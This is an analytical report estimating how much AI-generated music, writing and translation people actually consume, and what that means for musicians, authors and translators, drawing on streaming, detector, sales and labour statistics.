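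The Deezer-Ipsos surveys extend a year further and are more mixed. The share of streaming users who would listen to a fully AI-generated song out of curiosity fell from 66% in 2025 to 61% in 2026, while the share who would like to filter such music out fell from 45% to 41%. That looks more like people getting used to AI music than turning against it.

Listeners' stated dislike of AI music can affect what they play only if they know which tracks are AI, and three-quarters of them believe their playlists contain none. Labels would identify those tracks, and filters would let listeners exclude them. If the services label most AI tracks, the dislike reported in surveys should affect listening more in 2027 than it did in 2025.

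Listening habits are probably a bigger obstacle to AI music than dislike of it. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026), streaming services held 253 million tracks at the end of 2025. About 0.2% of these, or 541,000 tracks, received 49.4% of all streams that year. Almost half the tracks had fewer than ten plays each, and 88% had fewer than 1,000, the minimum for earning royalties on Spotify.

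Most AI uploads on Deezer get no plays, but a great many human uploads get none either. The gap between AI's share of uploads (half) and its share of streams (1%) is therefore a poor measure of how much people avoid AI music. The major record companies supplied only 3.8% of new tracks in 2025, and the other 96.2% shared the remaining listening.

Much of the remaining listening goes to old songs. In the United States in early 2026, recent releases made up a larger share of streams in world music than in any other genre, but only 34% of world music streams went to tracks less than 18 months old. In rock, 75% went to tracks more than five years old. Luminate also found that 60% of Generation Z listeners say they mostly listen to music from the 1990s or earlier, up from 18% in 2021. AI generators have produced convincing songs only since about 2024, so nearly all AI tracks compete for listening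 to new music, which is the smaller part of the total. If that part is a third, a genuine AI share of 0.15–0.45% of all listening is about 0.5–1.4% of listening to new music.

These figures give a rough ceiling on AI music's share of streams over the next few years. Suppose the 59% of users who don't ask for a filter would accept AI music, a third of their listening goes to new releases, and AI music gets a quarter of that. The ceiling is then 0.59 × 0.33 × 0.25, or about 5% of streams. A ban on recommending AI music might halve it. The quarter is a guess, and it could be much too low for music that people play to sleep or study, where few care who made it. The ceiling would also rise over time as today's AI songs become part of the older music people replay.

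### The CISAC forecast

The music industry's best-known forecast is far above this. CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, published it in December 2024 with the consultancy PMP Strategy. The forecast is that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, as much as €4 billion, are at risk by 2028. Deezer, which took part in the study, repeats these figures in its press releases.

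The forecast may prove right, but its numbers are closer to a scenario than a measurement because they depend on assumptions about how much of each market AI will take. The study put AI music's share in 2028 at about 20% of streaming revenue and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which license ready-made tracks for adverts and videos. Deezer's detector started a month after the study appeared, so the study could hardly have projected an observed trend. "At risk" is also a looser term than "lost", and CISAC represents the people who would gain from stronger protection against AI.

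The streaming part can now be checked. Spotify, Apple and several other services divide royalties in proportion to streams, so AI's share of paid streams is roughly the share of royalties that human artists lose. To go from a genuine share of 0.15–0.45% in June 2026 to 20% in the middle of 2028, AI would need six to seven doublings of the odds, or one every three to four months. Coding agents grew that fast, but Deezer's listening figures have shown no clear growth since January. Streaming as a whole is also still growing, by 9.8% worldwide in a year, many times what AI could have taken. An AI share of 20% by 2028 looks very unlikely, well under one chance in ten.

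The study also counted the harm from AI companies training on songs without paying for them. That harm has shrunk a little. Besides the settlements with Suno and Udio, Schomer lists more than a dozen licensing deals and partnerships since 2023. A German court also ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics. How much songwriters will be paid from these deals is still mostly unknown.

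The forecast could come closest to being right for music libraries. A company that needs thirty seconds of cheerful guitar for a video doesn't care about the artist, has no favourite old recording, and can generate a track instead of paying for a licence. Streaming shares don't measure this substitution, so a forecaster who wants to know whether AI is taking work from composers should look at the libraries' licence income and the number of commissions.

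## Writing: much produced, less known about reading

Deezer publishes figures for both the supply and use of AI music, but nobody does this for AI writing. Researchers have measured AI's share of many kinds of new text, with results ranging from about half of web articles to under 2% of articles in large newspapers. They have very little data on what people read.

### How much AI writes

The best-known count of AI writing, Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, covers new web articles. Graphite, a marketing agency, took 55,400 English-language articles dated January 2020 to March 2026 from the Common Crawl archive and ran them through three AI detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. An article counts as primarily AI if a detector attributes more of its text to AI than to people or, for GPTZero, if it labels the article "AI" or "mixed". The detectors wrongly flagged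 1.4–1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT. Correcting for their errors would change a share of 50% by less than half a percentage point.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimated AI use in biomedical abstracts from word counts instead of a detector. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, but the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Without AI, 67 of every 100 abstracts would have lacked the word, and AI added it to at least 17 of those 67, so AI helped write at least 17/67, or 25%, of abstracts.

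Adding more of the 379 words that chatbots favour raises this minimum. The team used the highest statistically stable value as its estimate, which came within two points of the truth in simulations. The method assumes that human vocabulary would otherwise have followed its old trend. It also counts light editing, so the result is the share of papers that were AI-assisted, not fully generated.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran a detector on more than 50,000 randomly chosen Amazon e-books and counted any book in which it found AI text. In the table, the article figures are for late in each year. The .com figures come from Pew Research Center and are for the first half of each year. The Pew figures are uncorrected, and about 1% is false positives from the detector.

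| Kind of text | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New web articles, primarily AI | about 0 | 36% | 48% | 51% | 50% (early 2026) |
| .com pages of any age, flagged as AI | 1.1% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 9.4% (early 2026) |
| Biomedical abstracts, any AI help | – | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% (December 2025) |
| Full biomedical papers, any AI help | – | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) |
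| New Amazon e-books, some AI text | about 0 | 30% | 45% | over half | over 60% (during 2025) |

The standard errors for abstracts are one or two points, but the choice of method changes the estimates far more. Earlier studies, including the same group's *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), used only the gap between a word's observed and expected frequency, which gives a lower bound. They put the 2024 share at 12–16%. Holzwarth and colleagues put it at 31% for abstracts, more than double the odds.

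AI books have mostly added to human-written ones rather than replacing them. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. If more than 60% of the later releases contained AI text, fewer than 120,000 a month did not, which is close to the 2022 figure.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that Pangram, an AI detector, labelled 9.1% of articles AI-generated or mixed in a sample of 186,507 that 1,528 newspapers published online in summer 2025. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 28% for weather reports and 31% for articles in languages other than English.

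Nobody seems to have repeated that audit in 2026, though there are hints of growth in two smaller samples. Desai and colleagues gave Pangram 1,000 news articles from late 2026, and it labelled 812 human, which leaves 19% with some AI text. They collected the articles to test detectors and may not have chosen them to represent the news. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reports a count by the news site Semafor, which covered 310 guest columns in the *Wall Street Journal*, *Washington Post* and *New York Times*. Pangram rated ten of them at least 80% AI and found some AI text in another 40.

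In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had written or revised up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases, about 18% in consumers' financial complaints, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job postings. Growth appeared to have stopped during 2024. They suggested that either everyone who wanted AI help already had it, or newer models wrote text that was harder to spot.

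The AI share of press releases has since grown again, though it may never have stopped growing. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 48% of releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI text in June 2026. This was about double the share a year earlier, which means the odds doubled about every eight months. Aerts wrote for Pangram itself. The 48% counts any release with at least one AI paragraph, so it can't be compared with the earlier figure of 24%, which is a share of text. The doubling is still a like-for-like comparison because both shares come from the same series.

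### How much of it people read

No one appears to have published AI writing's share of page views, reading time, or the articles newspaper subscribers open. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human-written ones but did not measure it.

Search results are the usual proxy for what people read. Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online* reports another Graphite finding, that people wrote 86% of the top Google results and 82% of the pages that chatbots cite. AI wrote the other 14% and 18%, at a time when it was producing about half of new articles.

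This gap exaggerates how much search engines favour human writing, because search results include pages from before ChatGPT. It is fairer to compare search results with pages of every age, and Pew's detector flagged only 5–7% of .com pages in 2025. The comparison is loose because Graphite used different pages and tools, but it doesn't suggest that AI text is scarcer in search results than on the web as a whole.

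Links between sites also hint at how much AI text people read. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by PageRank, a score that can be read as the share of time someone following links at random would spend on each site. In August 2026, AI text was on 24% of pages overall, but on 11.6% in the highest-scoring group, which includes Wikimedia and the *Financial Times*, and 27.5% in the lowest-scoring group, which includes a Louisville dog-walking service. If people read roughly where links lead, AI's share of reading is closer to 12% than to 24%. However, visits depend on much besides links, and the highest-scoring sites include platforms such as Wix that few people visit to read.

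Book sales are the only direct measure. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the AI-text detector Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched each book to its daily sales. "Light" AI text means up to 25% of the book, and "substantial" means more.

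| Detected AI text | Titles | Sales | Revenue | Top 5% by early sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Books with substantial AI text have a share of sales about 60% as large as their share of titles, a far smaller gap than in music. Their share of sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

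The sample makes AI look stronger than it is in the book trade as a whole. It leaves out everything published before 2023, nearly everything from traditional publishers, and self-published titles that hardly sold. That last exclusion probably helps explain why AI's share of titles is lower here than in Reimers and Waldfogel's random sample, where most AI books had very few readers.

Little is known about how much AI writing people read through subscriptions. Amazon doesn't seem to have published AI's share of reading on Kindle Unlimited, its subscription service, which lets members borrow as many books as they like. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the sales lead of human-only books over substantially AI ones was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more titles on the service. That would make sense if readers take more chances on unknown books when an extra one costs them nothing.

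Whether AI books have hurt human authors depends on the measure. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) report in a revised version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that authors who were already active before chatbots have kept up their output of books without AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared each book's revenue up to 90 days after release and found that, in seven of eight genres, books without AI text released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and revenue per book rose 35%.

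That pattern fits displacement, but a single genre is a weak control group, and the sales data came from a large publisher with an interest in copyright cases that such evidence could influence. The paper's more dramatic figure, that the number of selling titles grew 19-fold while revenue grew ninefold, is weak evidence because a catalogue that starts empty in January 2023 would grow enormously with or without AI.

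### Reader preferences, blind and labelled

Readers often can't tell AI prose and verse from human work, and some prefer the AI work. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed 1,634 people a mix of poems by well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. The participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. A second group of 696 people rated the poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm and scored the AI poems higher on most of them. Readers rated a poem lower when told it was AI-generated, whether or not it was.

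Most of the participants did not read poetry regularly, and trained readers reacted differently in a more demanding test. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked graduates of leading creative-writing programmes and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Then 28 expert and 131 ordinary readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

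When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages for quality (an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference), while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages, moderately for quality (1.87) and strongly for closeness to the author's style (8.16), and ordinary readers' preferences shifted in the same direction. The training and writing cost a median of $81 per author.

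A 450-word passage is much easier to write than a coherent novel, so this is evidence about style rather than about books. But sales data suggest that AI text is not the main reason AI books do badly. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the writers who took up AI were mostly inexperienced or had sold poorly before. When they compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap in readership remained. The gap also narrowed substantially between 2023 and 2025.

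Toff and Simon (2025), in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, ran a survey experiment with 1,483 Americans. Participants trusted news stories less when a label said AI had produced them, but they did not judge the stories less accurate or fair.

Readers seldom see such labels. The newspaper researchers checked 200 AI-flagged articles by hand and found no disclosure by the author in 193. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but doesn't tell buyers. For now, the blind results are therefore the better guide to what people will read. If labels became compulsory, AI's share of sales could fall even if the books stayed the same.

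### Why web articles stopped near half

Graphite estimated that 49.6% of articles were primarily AI-generated in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. Each quarter's sample had roughly 3,000 articles, so sampling error could hide a true rise of almost three points. Even at that rate, the odds that an article was primarily AI-generated would take about six years to double, whereas AI's share rose from almost nothing to 36% in the first year.

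One possible reason is that detectors miss articles by newer models. If the true share had risen to 60%, detectors would have to miss about 18% of AI articles to keep the measured share at 50%. If it had risen to 70%, they would have to miss 29%. Graphite tested the detectors on 6,000 articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and none missed more than 5% of any model's articles. But Epoch AI found miss rates of 10–18% when a model imitates samples of a particular author's writing. If every publisher used models this way, the true share could be near 60%.

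Training a model further on one author's work makes its text almost undetectable as AI writing. In the experiment with award-winning authors, detectors flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary prompting and 3% of those from models trained this way. Publishers of marketing articles have little reason to go to that trouble, so few are likely to.

Writers may also have moved from generating whole articles to using AI for part of the work. An article that is 40% AI counts as human under Graphite's rule, so such a shift could flatten the series while AI use kept spreading. In the three national newspapers, 86% of the AI-flagged opinion pieces were mixtures. But among Graphite's articles, Pangram found AI-assisted passages in only 1.9%, and GPTZero labelled 6.4% mixed. A large shift would have produced higher shares, unless most of the editing is too light for these tools to detect.

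Graphite favours the view that the ceiling is real. It suggests that publishers found AI articles did badly in search and stopped adding more. This is plausible, because a marketing article that Google doesn't show has almost no readers. It would also explain why growth stopped for articles but not for scientific papers, which don't depend on search traffic. However, Graphite's evidence is the low share of AI articles in search results, which is partly due to the age of the pages. The ceiling would also move if Google changed its ranking.

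AI's share of the wider web has not levelled off yet. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. Part of that rise would happen even if AI's share of new articles stayed at 50%, because new pages keep replacing older ones that people wrote.

From early 2023 to early 2025, AI wrote on average about 36% of new articles and was present on about 6% of all pages. By a rough calculation, if new pages in general resembled new articles, the web would have had to renew about 15% of its pages a year for the share of pages with AI to grow by 4.6 points a year. Since then, AI has written about 50% of new articles and been present on an average of 17% of all pages, so the same rate of renewal would have produced growth of about 5 points a year. Actual growth was about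 3 points a year higher. The difference must come from faster publishing or from kinds of page that Graphite doesn't count, such as those of small businesses. The two least central groups of sites hold 71% of pages and account for 79% of the increase since the end of 2021.

The best of the three explanations is therefore a real ceiling for search-driven articles, with some growth hidden in undetected or lightly edited text. This is little evidence about other kinds of writing. Liang and colleagues saw a pause in 2024, so even the article plateau may be temporary.

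### What a forecaster could have known in late 2022

When ChatGPT came out, the AI share of nearly every kind of text was below one percent, and most of the text that detectors flagged was false positives. The detector Pangram marks 5 of 5,029 national opinion pieces from before December 2022 as AI, or 0.1%. These may all be false positives, so that share can't be used to estimate growth.

Going by the record of earlier substitutes, a forecaster would have given AI about a three-in-ten chance of passing 10% of each kind of text within five years, which was far too low for production. AI's share of web articles passed 10% within a year, new e-books in 2023 and abstracts in 2024. Press releases were well past 10% by late 2024, and all web pages together reached about 11% in early 2025. Newspapers, at 9.1% in summer 2025, were the slowest of the large categories. A forecaster could have seen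 at the time that the tool was free, that it needed no new equipment, and that most writers could use it without permission.

Forecasters who expected a takeover did no better. A 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, repeated an estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Extrapolating from a year of data would also have overestimated AI's share. If AI wrote 1% of new web articles at ChatGPT's launch and 36% a year later, a straight line in log-odds gives 97% by November 2024, when the actual share was 48%.

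A forecaster would have done better by asking who had most to gain from AI and who could refuse it. Researchers who write in a second language gain more from help with English, and in 2025 AI was involved in 72% of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, against 37% elsewhere. Large newspapers have editors who can refuse AI copy, and their share of it was less than a fifth of the share at smaller newspapers. The same reasoning would have put marketing articles and self-published books first, since nobody checks them before publication.

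A forecast that readers would ignore cheap AI novels would have been right for the first year or so, then increasingly wrong as those novels rose to a fifth of new genre-fiction sales. A 2022 forecast about reading on the web still can't be scored.

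## Translation: from market share to lost work

Machines entered translation earlier than code, music or writing, and they already do nearly all of it, measured in words. Google Translate, which launched in 2006, translates about a trillion words a month, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander 2026). A professional working 20 days a month at 2,500 words a day translates 50,000 words, so matching Google Translate would take 20 million full-time translators. If the world has a million, which is probably an overestimate, humans do less than 5% of translation by word count.

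The profession has not shrunk by anything like 95%. The United States had 73,900 jobs for interpreters and translators in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. That is more than it had in 2016. Hardly anyone would have paid a translator for most of that trillion words. The total includes text from tourists' photos of menus, and a news page that ten thousand people translate is presumably counted ten thousand times.

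The amount of work translators lose depends on the *diversion rate*, the share of the machine's output that buyers would otherwise have ordered from a person. If the rate is one word in a thousand, Google Translate takes a billion words a month from translators, which is full-time work for 20,000 people, and if it is one in a hundred, it takes the work of 200,000. Nobody seems to have measured the rate, and it can't be worked out from the total word count.

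### How the machine share depends on the total

Other totals give very different shares for the same trade.

| Total | Date | Machine share |
|---|---|---|
| All words that anyone translates | spring 2026 | over 95% |
| Translation tasks in China, machine does some or all of the work | 2026 report | about 70% |
| European freelancers' translation projects, machine does some of the work | 2025 survey | 54% |
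| Translation tasks in China, machine does all of the work | 2026 report | nearly 30% |
| Spending on language services worldwide | 2025 | about 2% |
| Hours on one Wikipedia translation project | April 2026 | close to zero |

The Chinese figures come from the translation industry's annual report, as covered in 樊's *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (2026). Companies deliver nearly 30% of tasks by machine alone. In about another 40%, a person corrects a machine's draft, which the trade calls *post-editing*. The European figure comes from ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), in which translation companies put the machine share of their projects at 50%, close to the freelancers' 54%.

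Colliander cites a BBC estimate that companies sold $1.4 billion of machine translation directly in 2025, not counting general AI subscriptions. EUbusiness (2026) gives Mordor Intelligence's estimate of $71.8 billion for the whole language services market. Together these put machine translation at roughly 2% of spending, a rough figure because research firms disagree about what belongs in that market.

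The figures on hours come from the Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that uses AI to translate Wikipedia articles. Its founder, John Zimmerman, studied 119 articles that took 1,068 hours, about nine hours each. The translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication, so roughly 73% of the published text was AI-written even though people put in practically all of the hours.

AI's share of spending understates what human workers lose when AI is almost free, though spending is usually the best guide to those losses. Suppose buyers spend $100 million a year on human translation, then have a machine translate a fifth of the words at 2% of the price. They now pay translators $80 million and the machine's supplier $0.4 million. AI accounts for about 0.5% of spending, although translators have lost 20% of their income.

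### From share to volume and income

If the share is measured in units of work, such as words, two lines of arithmetic connect it to what people earn:

human volume = (1 - AI share) × total volume

human income = human volume × price per unit

Take a market of 10 million words a month in which AI has 0.5% of the words and people charge 10 cents a word. The table shows four ways it could change.

| Case | Total words | AI share | Human words | Average human price | Human income |
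|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 million | 0.5% | 9.95 million | 10 cents | $995,000 |
| AI share rises, market stays flat | 10 million | 20% | 8 million | 10 cents | $800,000 (-20%) |
| AI share rises, market grows 40% | 14 million | 20% | 11.2 million | 10 cents | $1,120,000 (+13%) |
| The same, but human prices fall 30% | 14 million | 20% | 11.2 million | 7 cents | $784,000 (-21%) |
| People post-edit half their words at half price | 10 million | 0.5% | 9.95 million | 7.5 cents | $746,000 (-25%) |

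In a flat market, translators lose about a fifth of their volume when AI's share rises from 0.5% to 20%. The market would have to grow 24% to offset that loss, double to offset a rise to 50%, and grow tenfold to offset a rise to 90%. Ordinary growth can therefore offset the early part of the rise in AI's share, but not the rest.

These lines are bookkeeping, and they don't give the displacement. In the case where the market grows by 40%, machines translate 2.8 million words. If buyers would never have ordered any of those from a person, AI has displaced nothing. If they would have ordered all of them, translators have lost 20% of the work they would otherwise have had, even though they are 13% busier than before. The diversion rate decides which it is:

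displaced volume = diversion rate × AI volume

The loss in the last row of the table doesn't show up in AI's market share. A translator still works on every text, so AI's share of finished work stays at 0.5%, but translators' income falls by more than it does when AI takes a fifth of a flat market.

This has happened to many translators. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes a Czech subtitler, Petr Čermoch, whose agency paid $5 per minute of video for translation and then $1.50 per minute for correcting a machine's draft. He would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator told the newspaper that agencies in her field had cut per-word rates by about half. If correcting a draft takes 70% as long as translating from scratch, halving the rate lowers hourly pay by 29%. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, finds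 thorough checking two or three times harder than translating, which would make the loss much larger. These few people may have had unusually bad experiences, but *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation (2025)* also raises concerns about platforms that impose poorly paid post-editing.

### Machine translation and American jobs

The most careful study of lost translation work is about Google Translate rather than ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app, and found that translator employment did worse in places that used it more. They summarise the work in *Lost in translation* (VoxEU, 2025).

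A simple comparison like this could mislead. People might use Google Translate more because their area has few translators, or something else about those areas, such as a weak economy, might hold down jobs. To address this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, which affects translators' jobs only through how much people use the app. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one, and the negative relationship held up.

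Frey estimates that about 28,000 jobs were lost that would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 78,300 jobs in 2023, so on that estimate the occupation was about a quarter smaller than it would have been.

That total is less certain than the finding about local differences. The study estimated use of the app from regional interest in Google Translate, which is only a proxy. Translators also work for clients elsewhere, so when a firm in Chicago switches to machine translation, a translator in Oregon may lose work. A comparison between areas can miss such losses, and it can exaggerate the national loss if work merely moves from one area to another.

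By Frey's account, American translation companies' revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is a 10% rise, but consumer prices rose about 18% over the same period, so revenue fell slightly after inflation.

### Official counts

Government statistics look much better for translators, at least at first. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* reports 25,410 interpreters and translators on American payrolls, two years before Google Translate launched. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 52,170 in May 2021 and 51,560 in May 2023. The number of jobs roughly doubled while machines took over most of the words being translated, and then stayed flat.

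The bureau's wider count, published with its ten-year forecasts, includes self-employed people. Slator, a research company that covers the language industry, reported the figures for 2016 and 2023. The 2024 figures are on O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*.

| Year of count | Jobs | Forecast growth over ten years | Forecast openings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | 18% | – |
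| 2023 | 78,300 | 2% | 7,500 |
| 2024 | 75,300 | 2% | 6,900 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 2% | 6,000 |

The bureau's 2016 forecast was 80,300 jobs by 2026, but in 2025 the occupation was 6,400 short. The bureau has kept forecasting 2% growth, each time from a lower starting point, and in two years it has cut expected openings by a fifth. Most openings replace people who leave, so a drop in openings would affect newcomers most.

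The self-employed account for the whole decline since 2023. Their number fell 17%, from about 25,100 in 2023 (32% of 78,300 jobs) to about 20,700 in 2025 (28% of 73,900), while the number of employees was about 53,200 in both years. Some of that fall may be noise, because the bureau gets its figures for self-employed people from a household survey, and only about one American worker in 8,000 is a self-employed translator or interpreter.

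Translators' pay has slipped relative to other jobs. The median interpreter or translator earned 25% more than the median American worker in May 2016 and 18% more in May 2025. The Financial Times compares translators with the *average* wage, which high earners pull up, and finds them consistently below it for the first time. It also finds that translators' share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak. A flat headcount while total employment grew by roughly a tenth after 2021 could explain about half of that drop. The rest probably happened before May 2021, when the pandemic was keeping people from meeting.

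### European companies and freelancers

Recent evidence from Europe points to worse outcomes. Volkova (2025), in *Europe’s Language Services in Decline*, reports a clear decline in revenue and employment across the translation and interpretation sector, at a time when AI language tools, changing client expectations and stronger competition are reshaping the market.

ELIS Research surveyed 1,322 respondents, including 654 freelancers and 179 language companies. Half of the companies said their revenue fell in 2024, by an average of 19%, and 18% said it rose, by an average of 16%. If revenue at the others didn't change, the average company lost about 7%. Among the companies, 39% had cut staff and 11% had added staff.

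Prices fell too, yet the companies reported a steady gross margin of 38% on translation. Gross margin is the share of revenue a company keeps after paying for the translation itself, so if it holds steady while prices fall, the company is cutting its translators' pay by about the same proportion. Only 57% of the freelancers said they earned enough from their work, and 23% were considering giving it up.

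ELIS Research warns that these are opinions, and that small companies and freelancers dominate the sample. It notes that large international companies suffered less, and that those specialising in speech, such as interpreting, were thriving. Most companies (77%) blamed structural change in the industry, mainly the rapid spread of language technology. Respondents are better placed to know that their revenue fell than to know why, and Europe's economy was weak in those years.

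Other surveys are consistent with this, with one exception. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union, found that more than a third of the translators who responded had lost work to generative AI and more than 40% said their income had lost value, according to *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI (2026)*. Colliander reports that in a survey by the Swedish union DIK, 36% of translators said AI had made it harder to get assignments and 46% said it was pushing pay down. But ITI (2026) reports that four universities surveyed 381 members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting and found moderately high job satisfaction, although some members were seriously considering leaving for lack of work.

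Surveys like these reach only people who still translate, so the more translators leave the profession, the more losses the surveys miss. On the other hand, translators who are angry about AI may be more likely to respond.

### Freelance platforms after ChatGPT

Freelance marketplaces provide the quickest evidence, because clients can stop posting jobs overnight. The number of new translation projects on the major platforms fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Oxford's Online Labour Index, which the Financial Times cites. This is a raw count, so some of the fall may reflect clients moving off the platforms or having less money to spend overall.

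Researchers deal with this by comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones before and after the release (difference-in-differences), so that a general slump affecting both groups cancels out. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)* covers several such studies. In one, translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT appeared, while web developers completed more and earned more. In another, translators' earnings fell while their prices changed little, so they were getting less work.

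Freelance writers have lost work as well. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) followed freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms, and found that those in the most exposed occupations, such as copywriting and proofreading, got about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less per month than they would have without ChatGPT. Top-rated freelancers were no better protected than the others. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for easily automated work, mainly writing and coding, fell 21% relative to posts for work that needs manual skills.

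The 2% and 21% losses can both be right because they measure different things. Established freelancers have repeat clients who don't advertise, so a drop in new posts most affects people looking for their first jobs. The studies also cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release, when models were far weaker than today's.

Translators seem to get fewer jobs on the platforms and lower rates at the agencies. This makes sense if clients who are happy with a machine translation don't post a job, while agencies that have promised their clients a checked text still need a person but pay that person less.

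### How loss and steady employment can both hold

Until recently, many people concluded that machines were not hurting translators. The OECD's *Not lost in translation* tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, summarized the result in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) as showing that translation apps had not reduced the number of postings. NPR wrote in an article carried by Michigan Public (2024) that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived".

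Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimated jobs that were never created, which don't appear in vacancy counts, so their result is compatible with steady vacancies in those years. Globalisation and migration were raising demand for translation while machines were meeting more of it. In the formula, the total grew fast enough to offset the machines' share, so translators saw a flat market.

The official count also combines interpreters, who work with speech, and translators, who work with text, which machines could translate earlier. In May 2023, schools and general hospitals employed 14,790 of the 51,560 interpreters and translators on American payrolls, or 29%, and much of their work is interpreting for parents and patients. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects video services for deaf people to raise demand for sign-language interpreters. If interpreting grows by 10% and translating shrinks by 10%,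 the combined count can stay the same.

Headcounts also don't show a fall in hours or rates. China had 6.867 million people working in translation according to the 2026 report, up 0.9% a year, but the industry's output fell in 2025. The output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, as 樊 notes, so part of the work may have moved to them. That would still be a loss for translators, since more of them were sharing less revenue.

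*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes the market as somewhat polarised, with cheap work under threat and technology-related language jobs doing well. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) describes Anna, a Chinese translator with her own company, who lost half her revenue in the pandemic and then specialised in medical work. She now charges up to 8,000 yuan a day for interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017, and has recovered most of the lost revenue. Surveying only people like her would give the impression that AI was good for the trade.

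### Losses that come before the share

A small AI share can already coincide with lost work because prices fall in response to an alternative before it is widely used. A client who could get a passable machine translation for free has a strong argument for a lower rate, and if the translator accepts it, they keep the job and AI's share doesn't change. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese rates for written translation fell from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters for premium work in 2017 to 150–200 or less for ordinary work now. The true fall is probably smaller because the two figures cover different grades of work, but translation companies there have also cut rates repeatedly since 2024, by 5–15 yuan at a time.

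Newcomers lose out before established workers do. Chinese translators used to start with cheap, simple jobs. Now machines draft those jobs and clients want people with years of experience, so beginners can't get the experience they need to be hired. In 2025 the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, one of the world's leading translation schools, announced that it would close its in-person graduate programmes in 2027. Many people in the field blame AI for the decision. The loss of newcomers takes years to show up in headcounts, because the people already in the job stay. Employment of young programmers also fell before agents had a measurable share of code, though AI may not have been the cause.

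Machines can also gain share without people losing work. Between 2004 and 2021, American employers doubled the number of interpreters and translators on their payrolls, while machines went from translating very little to translating most of the world's words. The number of pull requests people open on GitHub may similarly have held steady or grown as agents' share rose. In both cases total output grew, either because lower costs increased demand or because demand was rising anyway.

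Forecasting lost work requires a few data series besides AI's market share. The most useful is the price of human work, per word or per minute, since it can fall while the AI share is still under one percent. The number of advertised jobs and the number of people entering the trade can also change early. Post-edited work needs its own category, because counting it as human work hides the fall in pay, and counting it as machine work overstates job losses.

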